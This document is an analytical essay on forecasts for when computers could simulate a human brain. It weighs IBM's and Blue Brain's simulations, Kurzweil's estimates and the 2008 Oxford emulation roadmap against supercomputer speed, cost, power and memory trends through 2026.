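Fischetti adds that IBM expected to need 880,000 processors for a human-scale simulation. He says each processor in the 2009 run had 1 gigabyte of memory, but 880,000 of those would hold only 0.88 petabytes, less than a quarter of what Modha said a human-scale model required. The number makes sense if each unit has 4 gigabytes. Fischetti's 2,048 processors for a rat would then have 8 terabytes, exactly what the rat-scale run used, and the 880,000 for a human would have 3.5 petabytes. So 880,000 is probably the number of 2009 units that could store a human cortex, regardless of how fast they could simulate it.

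IBM had given an earlier, undated estimate when it presented the rat-scale model in 2007. Modha multiplied that model by 400 to reach the 22 billion neurons he then assumed for the human cortex, which gave 36.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s and 3.2 petabytes. He called this a naïve extrapolation and said that power consumption and floor space would become major obstacles. Within two years, the estimated speed requirement had risen 27-fold, while the memory requirement had barely changed. Most of the increase comes from the choice of running speed, since the 2007 estimate was for a machine as slow as the rat-scale run, which took 9 seconds for each simulated second at a firing rate of 1 hertz. The remaining factor of three may reflect the more elaborate model of 2009, which also used time steps a tenth as long. Its neurons were still among the simplest in use, and Modha had warned in 2007 that more complex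 ones would take even more resources.

### 530 billion neurons on Sequoia

In October 2012, seven years before the forecast date, the group simulated 530 billion neurons, over six times the number in a human brain, and 137 trillion synapses. The simulation ran on Sequoia, a Blue Gene/Q machine at Livermore with nearly 1.6 million processor cores and 1.5 petabytes of memory. *10^14* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012) reports that the simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time. It covered half a second of activity, so the run would have taken about 13 minutes.

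The simulation had 330 times as many neurons as the larger cat-scale run, but Sequoia had only about ten times Dawn's memory. IBM closed the gap by changing the model. The new simulator, Compass, reproduced TrueNorth, a chip the group was designing. The chip consisted of small cores, each with 256 neurons and a grid of 256 by 256 possible connections. Preissl, Wong and colleagues (2012), in *Compass*, reduced each synapse to a single bit and cut its storage 32-fold. At the 16 bytes per synapse of the cat-scale runs, 137 trillion synapses would have taken 2.2 petabytes, too much for Sequoia.

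Each neuron also had only 256 synapses, compared with about 10,000 in the brain. The number of neurons grew 330-fold because the simulation had about 15 times as many synapses in total and about 22 times fewer per neuron. The total of 137 trillion synapses is also an upper limit. It is the number of cores, 2.084 billion, multiplied by the 256 × 256 points in each core's grid where a synapse could be, whether or not it was switched on.

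The long-distance wiring between groups of cores followed a 77-region map of the macaque brain, and the program chose connections within each region by probability. Preissl and colleagues wanted to test the chip's design, estimate its power consumption and develop programs for it before it existed. They wrote that their goal was not to model the brain. According to Modha (2012), in *10^14*, the size of the run came from DARPA's target of 10^14 synapses, which was probably based on estimates for the human brain. Modha clarifies in the post, "We have not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain."

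The Sequoia simulation therefore can't count as an early success for the 2019 forecast. It had more than enough neurons and about two-thirds of the synapses that IBM had assumed for a human cortex, but it ran over 1,500 times too slowly and its synapses were much simpler. Modha's forecast was for a model with the same kinds of neurons and synapses as the cat-scale runs. If neuron count were the only test, computers would have passed the human brain in 2005 and again in 2012.

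### The dispute over "cat-scale"

IBM announced the cat-scale runs on 18 November 2009, and the paper won a Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing, the next day. On 23 November, Markram sent an angry letter to Bernard Meyerson, IBM's chief technology officer, and copied reporters. IBM was also Blue Brain's partner. Markram had already complained to Meyerson in 2007 about Modha's mouse-scale claim.

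The letter, quoted in eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*, described the model as "not even close to an ant's brain in complexity". Markram's scientific objection was that a point neuron leaves out nearly everything in a real one, including its branches and detailed ion channels. He also called IBM's synapses "totally trivial". He estimated that such a model was missing 99.999% of the brain, according to The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009), and thought that simulating a billion points on a large enough computer was no great feat.

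Modha had never claimed to have built a cat's brain. Asked in 2007 whether the rat-scale model was a rat brain, he answered "No" and added that it did not sniff cheese yet. With the 2009 announcement, he wrote that the cat-scale simulation did not chase the rat. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), he corrected every journalist who interviewed him, telling them, "No, no, it's not a cat brain. A cat-SCALE simulation." By scale he meant the number of neurons and synapses. IBM's models did reach cat scale in neurons, with about four to six times the 250 million later counted in a cat's cortex.

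Other people were less careful with the term. Vu, writing for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a partner in the work, called it a near real-time simulation of "a brain", although it ran at least 83 times slower than real time. Two years later, Fischetti wrote that IBM had completely simulated the brains of a mouse, a rat and a cat. Markram was right that the public would get the wrong idea, and IBM could have foreseen this when it named its models after animals. But it was unfair to call the work a hoax, because the paper stated that each neuron had a single compartment, and the prize was for computing.

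The work was an impressive feat of computing. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University whose group worked with IBM's competitors in the DARPA programme, told IEEE Spectrum that he didn't think other neural simulators could handle 147,000 processors. C2 had divided the work among them so evenly that their loads differed by only 0.3%. In terms of size, Izhikevich's run supports Markram's remark about the billion points, because it had at least 60 times as many neurons as IBM's and needed only 27 processors. But it took 50 days to simulate one second, which made it of little use for experiments, and IBM's simulation was thousands of times faster.

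Modha also reported that a stimulus spread through the layers of the simulated cortex much as it does in animals, and that the network alternated between active and quiet periods, as brains do in sleep. These results show that point neurons can reproduce some large-scale activity of the cortex, so Markram's figure of 99.999% is a poor measure of what the model could do. They are weak evidence that the model had a cat's abilities, though, because networks with very different wiring can produce similar rhythms.

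The forecast depends on how much computation Markram's extra detail requires. His Blue Brain column and IBM's rat-scale model both ran on Blue Gene/L computers, so they can be roughly compared. Blue Brain had about one neuron per processor and took 10 to 100 seconds to simulate one second. IBM had about 1,700 neurons per processor and took 9 seconds at a firing rate of 1 hertz. A detailed neuron therefore needed between 1,500 and 15,000 times as much computation as one of IBM's. That is 11 to 14 doublings, which would delay the forecast by more than a decade even if computers doubled in speed every year.

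Both men's forecasts were for 2019, since Markram had promised a brain within ten years that same summer. Both plans called for an exascale computer. IBM expected to run 20 billion point neurons in real time on such a machine, while Blue Brain, in its 2008 slides, allowed half a day to simulate each second of activity in 100 billion detailed neurons.

The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung argued in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* that more detail alone would not have turned Markram's model into a cat's brain, or a rat's. He agreed that simple models miss many complexities of real neurons, and he credited Markram with making his cells realistic. But nobody had a connectome of the cortex, so Blue Brain placed synapses by chance where branches touched, and researchers had already found real wiring that breaks that rule. Seung also objected that Blue Brain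 had no clear test of success. Anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and say that the result is like a brain, he wrote, and Markram's accusation against Modha raised the same question about Markram's own work.

Neither model had senses, muscles or a cerebellum, which organises movement. Terrence Sejnowski, another neuroscientist, wrote in Scientific American that the models' activity looked far more like sleep or epilepsy than like cat behaviour.

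## The 2008 Oxford roadmap and Kurzweil: how the date depends on detail

Markram and Modha disagreed about how much of a neuron a simulation has to include, and the computation their two models needed differed by 11 to 14 doublings. Predicting a date for simulating the human brain requires settling the same question. In 2005 Ray Kurzweil published two estimates of the computing power required, one a thousand times the other. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) listed eleven levels of detail and estimated when computers would be powerful enough for eight of them, with dates ranging from 2008 to 2201.

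### Kurzweil's two figures

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated that a computer needs about 10^16 calculations per second to match what a human brain does, and about 10^19 to copy the activity of the neurons themselves by simulating every synapse. The lower figure is for functional equivalence, which means that a program has to produce the same results as each part of the brain but may use any method.

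Kurzweil had reached almost the same lower figure in 1999. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He got to 10^19 by allowing about 1,000 calculations each time a synapse passes on a signal, because inputs can combine in complicated ways in a neuron's branches.

Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure in about 2013 and the higher one, which is 1,000 times as large, in about 2025. That is ten doublings in 12 years, or one every 14 months or so. At the doubling times of 12, 18 and 24 months used in the first section, ten doublings take 10, 15 and 20 years, so a forecaster who uses the lower figure when the higher one is right will be at least ten years too early.

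### The roadmap's dates

The Oxford roadmap came out of a May 2007 workshop with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. The coarsest model it describes contains no neurons, only large modules that process information. The finest includes quantum effects in and between molecules. For the levels in the table below, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing speed needed to simulate a human brain in real time. They multiplied the number of things a computer has to track by the operations per update and the updates per second. The doublings column compares each level's speed with that of the level above it.

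| Level of detail | Memory (terabytes) | Speed (FLOP/s) | Doublings added | Top supercomputer | $1 million of ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | – | 2008 | 2023 |
| Spiking network | 8,000 | 10^18 | 10.0 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 10,000 | 10^22 | 13.3 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Small molecules | 1 million | 10^25 | 10.0 | 2044 | 2087 |
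| Proteins | 10 million | 10^26 | 3.3 | 2048 | 2093 |
| States of protein complexes | 100 million | 10^27 | 3.3 | 2052 | 2100 |
| Locations of complexes | 1 billion | 10^30 | 10.0 | 2063 | 2119 |
| Single molecules | 310 trillion | 10^43 | 43.2 | 2111 | 2201 |

A spiking network consists of point neurons that send pulses to one another. An electrophysiological model also includes the neurons' branches and ion channels, as Blue Brain's did.

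The supercomputer dates start from Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos that reached 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, and assume that the speed of the best machines grows tenfold every 3.7 years, or doubles every 13 months. The dates in the last column are for a fixed budget of $1 million spent on ordinary computers, whose speed per dollar grows tenfold every 6.4 years, or doubles every 23 months. The two columns differ in the same way as the fastest and slowest columns of the table in the first section. For electrophysiology, their dates are 35 years apart.

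In the original table, both columns are labelled "$1 million", but the supercomputer dates can't be for that price, because Roadrunner cost about $100 million. Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formula for supercomputer speed per dollar. By that formula, a $1 million supercomputer would be fast enough to simulate the brain as a spiking network in about 2026, and at the level of electrophysiology in about 2041. A $1 billion machine would be fast enough in about 2015 and 2030. So the roadmap allows for a fairly detailed simulation of a human brain by 2030, if somebody spends a billion dollars on the computer and supercomputers keep doubling in speed every 13 months for 22 years.

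Some of the figures in the table also don't follow from their inputs. A spiking network with 10^15 connections, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates per second needs 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times the listed figure. For electrophysiology, the roadmap gives 1,000 operations per millisecond for each of 10^15 compartments, or 10^21 FLOP/s. The listed total is ten times higher, apparently because it was calculated with 10,000 time steps per second instead of 1,000 milliseconds. With both corrections, the supercomputer dates become 2022 and 2030, and the gap between the two levels shrinks from 14 years to about seven. Sandberg and Bostrom described their inputs as order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable". A single factor of ten matters little, but these two errors are in opposite directions, so both widen the gap.

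Going from the spiking network to the electrophysiological model requires much more processing speed but little more memory. The brain's state takes up 8,000 terabytes in the first and 10,000 in the second, and the roadmap projects that $1 million will buy either amount by 2019. Modeling small molecules requires a hundred times as much memory, which moves the date to 2029.

The roadmap sets its dates for animal brains by their number of synapses relative to a human brain, which it puts at 3% for a cat and 0.1% for a mouse. On the supercomputer trend, the hardware to simulate a cat brain arrives 5.6 years before the hardware for a human brain, and the hardware for a mouse brain 11 years before. For an electrophysiological simulation, that would be 2022 for a mouse and 2027 for a cat.

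The later dates depend on decades of steady growth that Sandberg and Bostrom did not take for granted. They cite a 2004 study of the limits of existing chip technology, which expected heat to become the main obstacle for large parallel machines and put their eventual speed between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP/s. The roadmap's figure for electrophysiology is above that range, and the finer levels are far above it. (Exascale itself came three years after the roadmap's date for a spiking network.)

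### What the extra computation is for

According to figures by Izhikevich that the roadmap reproduces, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes about 5 operations per simulated millisecond, and a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes about 1,200. The integrate-and-fire model tracks only a voltage, while the Hodgkin-Huxley model also tracks the currents through different kinds of ion channel, and each current depends on gates that open and close as the voltage changes. This added detail increases the computation by a factor of 240, or 7.9 doublings, even though both models treat the neuron as a single point.

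In a network of point neurons, though, nearly all the computation goes into the synapses, as it did in IBM's runs. Updating 10^11 integrate-and-fire neurons takes 5 × 10^14 operations per second, and the roadmap's total is at least 2,000 times that.

Adding branches multiplies the computation each neuron requires. Modellers treat a branch as an electrical cable and divide it into compartments. Current flows from one compartment to the next, so inputs far from the cell body arrive weaker and later than those nearby. Modellers commonly make each compartment short enough that the voltage differs by only about 5% between neighbours, which in heavily branched neurons may mean lengths of 10 micrometres or less. The roadmap assumes roughly one compartment per synapse, or 10,000 per neuron. If each compartment has its own ion channels, it requires about as much computation as a complete Hodgkin-Huxley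 point neuron, so simulating the whole neuron takes another 13.3 doublings. Blue Brain's column had about 350 compartments per neuron, so even Markram's model was nearly five doublings short of this standard.

Simulating ion channels also requires smaller time steps. The channels can open within 0.1 milliseconds, so a model that follows them has to update everything about 10,000 times per simulated second, compared with the 1,000 updates the roadmap allows for a spiking network.

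Sandberg and Bostrom compare an emulation with fixed synapses, like those in Izhikevich's 2005 run, to a severely confused mind that can't form new memories. Simple learning rules like the one in IBM's simulator depend on the timing of pulses to a precision of under 5 milliseconds. Other models add a few variables for how a synapse tires or becomes more responsive with repeated use, and the most detailed follow more than 30 substances. With 10^15 synapses, even one extra byte for each takes up 1,000 terabytes.

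At the level of small molecules, the roadmap divides the brain into 10^16 compartments and tracks the concentrations of about 100 substances in each. This raises the required speed a thousandfold, which delays the date by 10, 15 or 20 years at the three usual doubling times. The increase may be exaggerated, because the roadmap updates every concentration 10,000 times a second. Some chemical processes in neurons are that fast, but others take weeks, and gene activity changes over minutes to hours. If 100 updates a second were enough for most substances, the requirement would fall from 10^25 to about 10^23 FLOP/s, which is 6.6 fewer doublings.

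To simulate the brain at the level of single molecules, a computer would have to follow 10^25 of them in steps of a millionth of a billionth of a second. Getting there from the previous level takes 43 doublings of computing power, or 43 to 86 years.

A brain simulation can leave out the movements of individual molecules if they don't affect what the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation. Computers have it, so a program that imitates an old machine can copy the ones and zeros and ignore the currents in the wires. In turbulent water, however, small eddies affect large ones, so a model that leaves out the small ones is inaccurate. The roadmap assumes that the brain has a suitable cut-off somewhere between atoms and whole regions, without which whole-brain emulation would be infeasible at any date.

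In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, most participants thought an emulation would need a level of detail between spiking networks and small molecules. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need to model protein complexes. The majority's range alone covers dates from 2019 to 2044 on the supercomputer trend and from 2042 to 2087 with a $1 million budget. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models are detailed enough.

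### Estimates from 2024 and 2025

Computers had become about a thousand times faster by the 2020s, but the range of estimates had not narrowed much. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody yet knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. They estimated the hardware that two specific models would need for four animals.

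The simpler model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, with synapses whose effect rises and fades after each pulse. The other uses five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, with synapses that strengthen or weaken over short periods of use. Zanichelli and colleagues found that the computing requirement for either a worm (*C. elegans*) or a fruit fly would be within reach of one modern graphics processor (GPU). A mouse brain would probably take a fairly small cluster of GPUs. A human brain would take a very large cluster, though no larger than the biggest ones companies have built to train AI models. These estimates can't be compared directly with the roadmap's dates because they count 16-bit operations, which chips can do much faster than the 64-bit operations used to rank supercomputers.

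Most of the optimism comes from assuming five compartments per neuron. Using Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 operations per millisecond for each compartment, 86 billion neurons with five compartments each need about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, not counting synapses. The roadmap's 10,000 compartments per neuron would require 2,000 times as much computation. This modelling decision alone adds 11 doublings, or 11 to 22 years. Zanichelli and colleagues write that two to five compartments are thought to be enough in many situations, but warn that highly detailed models could need hundreds.

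The estimates fall further if the computer updates a synapse only when a pulse arrives, as IBM's simulator did. This can reduce the work by a factor of 100 or more, equivalent to at least 6.6 doublings of computing power. But the method is hard to apply to Hodgkin-Huxley neurons because their voltages change continuously.

Both models leave out long-term changes in synapses, so a human brain simulated this way could not form new memories. They also leave out glial cells and neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. The estimates count only the arithmetic, but Zanichelli and colleagues think computer memory and the connections between chips are now the main hardware limits for mammal brains.

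A chart in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024), from Sandia National Laboratories, shows how much more computation brain simulations might need as they become larger and more detailed. It plots the number of operations needed to simulate one second of brain activity on a scale from 10^9 to 10^27. The number first rises with the size of the model, up to 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses. It then rises further as the model stays that size but gains synapses that behave randomly, then learning, and then neurons with realistic branches.

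Wang and Aimone commented on a Chinese simulation of 86 billion simple neurons, which had roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses and used roughly a tenth of the power of an exascale machine. They inferred that the largest computers of 2024 were about powerful enough to include every synapse. On their scale, then, simulating a full-size brain with simple neurons takes around 10^18 operations. If added complexity raised the requirement to 10^27, the top of the scale, computers would need another 30 doublings, more than the 23 that separate a rat's cortical column from a human brain. Counting from the first exascale machine in 2022, that would take until 2052, 2067 or 2082, for doubling times of one, one and a half, or two years.

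The right-hand side of the chart is weak evidence for any of these dates. Wang and Aimone acknowledge that they are speculating about how much complexity will add. They predict that learning and branches may eventually make neurons require more computation than synapses, which simpler forecasts miss. They also point out that learning takes from seconds to months, so researchers would like simulations to run much faster than real time. Running 100 times faster adds another 6.6 doublings, which almost no forecast of a human brain simulation includes.

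### Do neurons compute more than Kurzweil allowed?

The main objection to Kurzweil's 10^16 is that it multiplies neurons by connections and by firing rate, as if a neuron only added up its inputs. When enough inputs reach the same dendrite (one of the branches that receive signals) at nearly the same time, the dendrite can produce its own local pulse. The pulse may make the whole neuron fire, or it may briefly make neighbouring branches more sensitive. The neuron then works more like a small network with several layers than like a single unit. A signal at a synapse can also set off chains of reactions between proteins and even change which genes are active, so an adjustable number doesn't fully describe a synapse.

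If each dendrite is treated as a filter that combines signals over space and time, simulating the brain takes about 10^21 operations per second, not counting proteins and genes. This is 100,000 times Kurzweil's lower figure. Reaching it takes another 16.6 doublings, which delays his date by 17, 25 or 33 years if each doubling takes 12, 18 or 24 months.

The biology behind the objection is sound. Sandberg and Bostrom describe the discovery that single neurons have significant computing resources as one of the most important in recent computational neuroscience, and they think it possible that a point neuron can't reproduce what dendrites do. The objection succeeds against 10^16 as an estimate of the computation needed to simulate neurons. Kurzweil's figure of 10^19 is harder to dismiss, because it already includes a factor of 1,000 for interactions in the branches. The roadmap also accounted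 for dendrites from the start, so someone who accepts the objection can use a lower row of its table, the one for electrophysiology. The figure there is 10^22, or 10^21 after the correction above, and the corrected figure is 100 times Kurzweil's, a difference of 7 to 13 years.

The brain may not need 10^21 operations per second. That number depends on the equations chosen to describe a dendrite, and a different description might give the same output with far fewer operations. Izhikevich, for example, simplified the Hodgkin-Huxley equations to two variables, which cut the computation from 1,200 operations per millisecond to 13. His model can produce 21 types of firing behaviour, compared with 19 for the original. If a similar simplification works for dendrites, most of the extra computation is unnecessary.

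Other reasons to expect that function survives simplification come from studies of neurons and synapses. A 2006 review by Herz and colleagues, which the roadmap cites, concluded that model neurons with a few compartments can do most of the computations known to matter for particular tasks. Synaptic chemistry may also be simpler than it looks, because many of the roughly 200 substances involved may be duplicates that make a few basic functions more reliable. Ralph Merkle, who took part in the Oxford workshop, had estimated from the brain's energy supply that it performs only 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second. His argument limits the number of signals that nerve fibres can carry, but it hardly accounts for what happens inside a dendrite between signals.

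The case for simplification also has gaps. Herz and colleagues made a possible exception for some of the ways that dendrites combine inputs, which is the point in dispute. Izhikevich's comparison covered only the cell body, not dendrites or synapses. The amount of computation his model saves also depends on the accuracy required. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it takes 10 to 40 operations per millisecond when run coarsely, but hundreds or thousands with smaller time steps, so at high accuracy it may need no less computation than Hodgkin-Huxley. A model neuron that fires in the right patterns on its own might still learn the wrong things in a network.

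Kurzweil's lower figure relies on a more drastic simplification, in which programmers replace whole circuits with software that does the same job. This could work even if every dendrite is as complicated as the critics believe. But Sandberg and Bostrom note that coarser models need much more understanding, though much less computing power, since a programmer can copy a neuron without knowing what it is for but must know what a circuit does to replace it. A forecaster who chooses 10^16 therefore gets an earlier hardware date but also depends on advances in neuroscience that Moore's law can't predict.

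### How to find out

Comparing models of the same tissue would do more to settle how much detail is needed than further estimates would. Sandberg and Bostrom propose building one small model in as much detail as possible, then removing details until its behaviour changes noticeably. If a network responds as before without its branches, they were unnecessary for those responses. Researchers would have to repeat the test with new inputs and after the network had learned something, because a simplified model can match the cases used to adjust it but fail on others.

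The detailed model itself has to be right, and only measurements of a living brain can show whether it is. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend recording the activity, wiring and molecules of the same individual animals, starting with worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies. Switching selected neurons on or off and checking whether the model predicts the result is a harder test than matching recordings of ordinary activity, because very different models can match the same recordings. A real brain doesn't respond in exactly the same way twice, so a reasonable standard is that the model's errors should be smaller than the animal's own variation from one trial to the next.

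If a point-neuron model of a fly passed such tests, including those that involve learning, the case for the roadmap's levels that need less computing power would be much stronger. If it failed and a model with dendrites passed, forecasters would have to add the doublings needed for the electrophysiology level. Results from a fly wouldn't prove anything about human neurons, which are larger and have more synapses, but they would give forecasters experimental evidence to use in place of a poll of workshop participants.

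We already have enough computing power for this experiment. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons. Even with 10,000 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments per neuron, which is generous for such small cells, simulating them in real time would take less than 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about twice the speed of Roadrunner. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that they saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate brain immediately, although scientists still knew little about the wiring. Fly connectomes now exist, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that data on both wiring and activity from the same animal are exceptionally rare.

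## The machines since 2005: speed, price, memory and power

A computer from 2008 would be fast enough to simulate a fruit fly's brain, even with very detailed neurons, but a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. Forecasters estimate when computers will be fast enough for larger brains by assuming that speed doubles every 12, 18 or 24 months. We can now check these doubling times against more than twenty years of records.

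The best record is TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers published every June and November. To enter, owners run High Performance Linpack, a program that solves a very large system of linear equations. In the table below, "measured speed" is a machine's Linpack result, and "peak speed" is the speed it would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy on every clock cycle.

### The fastest computers from 2005 to 2026

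| Machine | Led the list in | Peak speed (10^15 FLOP/s) | Measured speed (10^15 FLOP/s) | Memory (petabytes) | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Gene/L, US | 2005 | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.03 | 1.4 |
| K computer, Japan | 2011 | 11.3 | 10.5 | 1.4 | 12.7 |
| Tianhe-2, China | 2013 | 54.9 | 33.9 | 1.4 | 17.8 |
| TaihuLight, China | 2016 | 125 | 93 | 1.3 | 15.4 |
| Summit, US | 2018 | 201 | 144 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
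| Fugaku, Japan | 2020 | 537 | 442 | 4.9 | 29.9 |
| Frontier, US | 2022 | 2,056 | 1,353 | 9.6 | 24.6 |
| El Capitan, US | 2024 | 2,821 | 1,809 | 5.8 | 29.7 |
| LineShine, China | 2026 | 2,736 | 2,198 | 13 | 42.2 |

The speed and power figures come from TOP500 (2005), TOP500's *November 2011* (2011), TOP500 (2013), TOP500's *November 2018* (2018) and TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Those for Fugaku, Frontier and El Capitan are from June 2026, after upgrades. The memory figures come from TechRadar's *Blue Gene /L retains top supercomputer title*, Fujitsu's *K computer* (2012) and Data Center Knowledge's *Top 10 Supercomputers, Illustrated (June 2013)* (2013). Summit's memory figure comes from WikiChip, and the rest come from Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026).

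LineShine has 22,680 nodes, each with a peak of 120.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, for a total peak of about 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. From November 2005 to June 2026, the measured speed of the leading machine rose 7,800-fold, which is 12.9 doublings, or one every 19 months. Peak speed doubled at the same rate.

The measured speed of the fastest supercomputer doubled every 13 months until June 2013 and every 26 months after that. The Oxford roadmap of 2008 had assumed a doubling every 13 months throughout, which held for only five years. Had that rate continued, the fastest machine in June 2026 would have been about 60 times as fast as LineShine. The list of the 500 fastest machines also changes less than it used to. In November 2026, the top ten were the same as in June, and only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest ever recorded (TOP500, 2026).

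The roadmap's date for a supercomputer reaching 10^22 FLOP/s, its figure for an electrophysiological model of the human brain, was 2033. Reaching that from LineShine's measured speed would take another 12.2 doublings, which at 26 months each means about 2053. With the figure corrected to 10^21 FLOP/s, the date moves from 2030 to about 2045.

Kurzweil's forecasts were more accurate. He expected 10^16 calculations per second in about 2013, and the K computer reached that speed in 2011. He expected 10^19 in about 2025. No machine on the TOP500 list has come close in the 64-bit arithmetic used for the ranking, but El Capitan reached 1.67 × 10^19 on a related test that allows less precise numbers for part of the work.

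Going from a rat's cortical column to a mouse brain takes 12.8 doublings, almost exactly the growth in the fastest supercomputers since 2006. A human brain needs another 10.2, which would take until about 2050 at the rate peak speed has grown since 2013.

### Starting from a smaller machine

The column ran on the Blue Gene in Lausanne, which TOP500 ranked 13th in November 2005. The top-ranked machine, Blue Gene/L, contained the same kind of processor but had 131,072 cores, 16 times as many as the 8,192 in Lausanne.

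From the Lausanne machine to LineShine, peak speed appears to have risen 119,000-fold, doubling every 14.6 months. Four of those 16.9 doublings don't reflect progress in computing, because a buyer with enough money could have had them in 2005 by ordering more racks. At 14.6 months per doubling, the extrapolation reaches a human brain in 2035, but at the leading machines' 19 months, it gets there in late 2043.

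Blue Brain and IBM's group both enlarged their simulations for a while by moving to bigger machines, but a team that already uses all of the world's largest computer must wait for a better one.

### Denser chips and bigger machines

A machine's peak speed is its number of cores times the operations each core can do per clock tick times the number of ticks per second. Splitting the growth in speed into these three factors makes it clearer what has changed since 2005.

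| | Blue Gene/L | LineShine | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 131,072 | 13,789,440 | 6.7 |
| Operations per core per tick | 4 | 128 | 5.0 |
| Ticks per second | 0.7 billion | 1.55 billion | 1.1 |

The increase in cores comes entirely from fitting more of them onto each processor. Blue Gene/L had 65,536 processors with two cores each, while LineShine has 45,360 with 304 cores each. The number of processors fell by nearly a third, but each one's share of the machine's power rose from about 22 watts to 930.

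The five doublings in the middle row come from wider arithmetic units. Each LineShine core can multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which suits Linpack and artificial neural networks. The data in a brain simulation rarely form such regular blocks, so the simulation may gain little from these doublings.

A second way to split the growth is into efficiency (speed per watt) and total power. The table counts doublings of measured speed.

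| Period | Speed | From efficiency | From more power |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005 to June 2013 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| June 2013 to June 2026 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

Efficiency improved at a fairly similar pace in both periods, doubling every 28 months in the first and every 33 in the second, but growth in the size of the machines slowed sharply. The leader's power use rose more than twelvefold between 2005 and 2013, then little more than doubled in the following 13 years. More than half of the fast growth in speed that forecasters saw around 2010 came from using more power. For example, TOP500 listed Blue Gene/L at half its final size in June 2005, and by November its speed and power use had both doubled.

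The exact split depends on which machines one compares, because some top-ranked machines are less efficient than others from the same period. LineShine does 52 billion operations per second per watt, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), and El Capitan does 61 billion. The difference is about a fifth of a doubling, too small to affect the pattern.

### What the money buys

The Oxford roadmap put the cost of Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer in 2008, at about $100 million. El Capitan cost about $600 million and has about 2,000 times Roadrunner's peak speed. Speed per dollar therefore rose about 340-fold in a little over 16 years, doubling every 23 months, or about every 22 months after adjusting for inflation. The roadmap assumed a doubling every 23 months for ordinary computers, so its slower, fixed-budget trend has held up much better than its supercomputer trend.

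Performance per dollar improves more slowly for specialised chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, has estimated that it rises by about 30% a year for the chips used for AI, or one doubling every 32 months. A million dollars' share of El Capitan provides about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s of measured speed, while the roadmap's figure for a human brain made of point neurons is 10^18. Closing that gap requires 8.4 doublings, which would take until 2041 at 23 months each and until 2047 at 32 months each.

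Companies that train AI models have simply spent more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, doubling every nine months, which is faster than any version of Moore's law. Their power use doubled every year, and their cost rose nearly as fast. Performance per watt and per dollar therefore improved by only about 25% to 35% a year, and the rest of the growth again came from building larger machines.

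The TOP500 list leaves out most of this growth because participation is voluntary. In The Express Tribune (2026), Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation says that LineShine would not make the top five if the largest cloud companies submitted their systems. So the slowdown since 2013 is partly a slowdown in government spending on scientific computers.

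Pilz and colleagues calculated that if the trend continues, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will do 2 × 10^22 operations per second, contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. In theory, that would be enough for the roadmap's electrophysiological model in the year of the popular forecast, but neuroscientists would need access to a machine that cost over 300 times as much as El Capitan.

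The speed is also for 16-bit numbers, which are too coarse for some parts of the simulation. Near −65 millivolts, a typical resting voltage for a neuron, neighbouring values in the common 16-bit format are 0.0625 millivolts apart. In a model with 10,000 time steps a second, a voltage may change by less than half that amount in one step, and rounding then removes the change. Programmers can avoid this, with some loss of speed, by storing the difference from the resting voltage or by keeping a few quantities at higher precision, so precision is a smaller obstacle than memory.

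### Why peak speed misleads

When a model neuron fires, the computer looks up the list of that neuron's targets, which may number in the thousands. For each target, it reads the strength of the synapse and the delay before the signal arrives, then adds a number to the target's future input. The addition takes almost no time, but the targets' data are scattered through memory, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for them.

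LineShine's specifications show the imbalance between processor and memory speed. Dongarra, a computer scientist who helped to create TOP500, reports that each processor can do 60.3 × 10^12 operations per second and that its fastest memory delivers about 4 × 10^12 bytes per second. A synapse in IBM's cat-scale simulations takes up 16 bytes, and the processor can do about 240 operations in the time those bytes take to arrive. The roadmap allows 10 operations for updating a synapse, so the processor is busy only about 4% of the time, even if the data arrive in perfect order. In practice, memory delivers data in larger blocks, and a program that needs only a few bytes from each block wastes most of the data.

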